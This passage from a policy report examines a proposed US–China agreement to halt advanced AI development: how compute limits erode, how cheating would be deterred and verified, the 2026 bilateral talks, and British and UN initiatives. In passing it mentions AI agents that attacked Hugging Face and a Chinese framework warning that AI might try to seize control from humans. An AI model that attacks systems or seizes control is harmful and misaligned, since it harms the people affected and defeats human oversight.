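| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

After just over four years, a developer could match the original limit with a training run too small to need approval. Cheaper and faster chips would shorten that time. Governments could lower the thresholds every year, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

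The draft's limits on research would slow this erosion. If they halved the speed of progress, so that each threefold improvement took two years, reaching the same point would take more than eight years. But progress is not always steady. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery could undo nearly two years of protection with little warning. A different way of building AI might need so few chips that tracking them would hardly matter.

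A compute limit can probably delay advanced AI by several years, and by more if research slows down. It's much less likely to last for the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. They admit that their draft would probably have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but may not be if governments wait.

### What happens when someone cheats

Under the draft, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and export controls on chips against countries that break the agreement or refuse to join. If these failed, members could disrupt the work by other means, which could presumably include sabotage or air strikes. Threatening such attacks might be credible against a small country, but it would be very dangerous against China or the United States. If one of those two broke the agreement, the more likely punishment is that the other would start racing again.

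That might be enough. In the original game, which has no risk of extinction, a country that cheats scores 4 if it succeeds in secret, but 2 if the other side discovers the project in time and resumes its own. An honest halt scores 3, so cheating is worth less than halting if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the country also thinks cheating carries a 3% risk of extinction, which again scores −16, a 21% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. The less a country fears extinction, the more reliable inspections have to be.

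If a country secretly breaks the agreement, the other side must discover the project before it gives that country a useful lead. Krueger would get rid of the chips so that a violation would take longer. Scher and colleagues think a country without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and rely on inspections and a firm response to violations.

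Unclear evidence would put the agreement under the most strain. Suppose American intelligence officers see unexplained construction in western China and think there is a 30% chance it is a secret AI project. The president could demand an inspection, but if China refused, she would have to decide whether to keep an agreement that her rival might be breaking. If she restarted American development and the building turned out to be something else, she would have revived the race by mistake. The draft allows for surprise inspections, but no text can guarantee that a nuclear power will admit inspectors during a crisis.

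Other countries would also need to join an agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues expect that the closest developer elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. They think most countries would join if the United States and China offered them security and access to AI, or threatened sanctions. This seems reasonable for countries with few chips, which would lose little by joining.

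### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build trust and make each side's work more visible, then adding limits as political support grows. The United States and China may have taken a first step toward this in the autumn of 2026, but neither has announced an agreement to slow development.

The U.S. and Chinese governments held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the talks their first AI dialogue, although officials had also met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) described Xi as more measured. He said at the White House that the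 two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The two governments met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
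|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions that AI makes | Closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

In a speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent explained what the American side wanted from the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. He also warned against illusions about the differences between them. Such an exchange might show each country how seriously the other takes the danger.

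Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the day after the meeting, and said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". This was a real change from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that there were no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Frudd reports that Trump also told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", which a halt very likely would.

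The military understanding builds on one from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding may reduce the chance of an accidental war. But neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also restricts only how armies use AI, so both countries could obey it while building superintelligence as fast as they can. Bessent called the race a separate matter and said the United States "must stay ahead."

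The incident channel is also separate from a halt, because it concerns accidents that have already happened. To halt development, the United States and China would have to agree on what nobody may build and let each other check compliance. The channel would serve a narrower purpose. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might assume that the American government had sent them, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on which ones to pass on. They would also have to protect sensitive information, since a warning about a rogue agent might reveal what a company's best model can do.

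McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The November announcement went slightly further, but it is too vague to prove him wrong.

### Whether China would want a halt

Xi's statements leave room for a halt without committing him to one. In Shenzhen he again said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese government framework on AI safety from 2024 also warned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. But "human control" can also mean government control over what companies and their chatbots do, which would not require limiting AI's capabilities. Chinese leaders could easily talk about the danger while their companies race, as American leaders do.

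China's leaders also have reason to suspect that a halt would mainly protect the American lead. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. These aims are compatible in principle, because with fewer chips China has less to gain from racing and more to gain from a joint halt. But it may be hard to persuade Xi that the United States wants both countries to slow down equally while it is restricting China's access to chips.

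Export controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could now track most advanced chips through a few suppliers outside China, but if China builds its own supply chain, they would also need access to Chinese factories. Trump has said that China will make its own chips if the United States does not sell them. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, as the country develops its own. He thinks Chinese companies are probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to negotiate while the supply chain is easy to monitor.

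### Other governments

Britain has made the most ambitious recent proposal outside the two leading countries. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

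Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the group's summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of these safeguards is a halt, and the binding rules that more than 100 British parliamentarians have backed would not be a ban either.

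Even this milder plan faces American resistance. In September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report by enikos.gr on Politico's coverage, says one person familiar with the British discussions described the plan as something like a "coalition of the willing". It also reports that Burnham is likely to avoid a major push at the Miami summit in December and start with private talks.

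A coalition without the United States and China could not halt frontier AI by signing a treaty, since most of the development takes place in those two countries. But some possible members could make development slower and more expensive. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan both depend on American protection, though, so they would probably act against American wishes only if they were very frightened.

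Sam Altman and Dario Amodei took their warnings about AI to the UN Security Council in September. The council could eventually help extend a halt to other countries, because it can make decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all countries to stop terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could also make a US–Chinese agreement on AI binding on every member, but the two countries would have to agree first, because either could veto the resolution.
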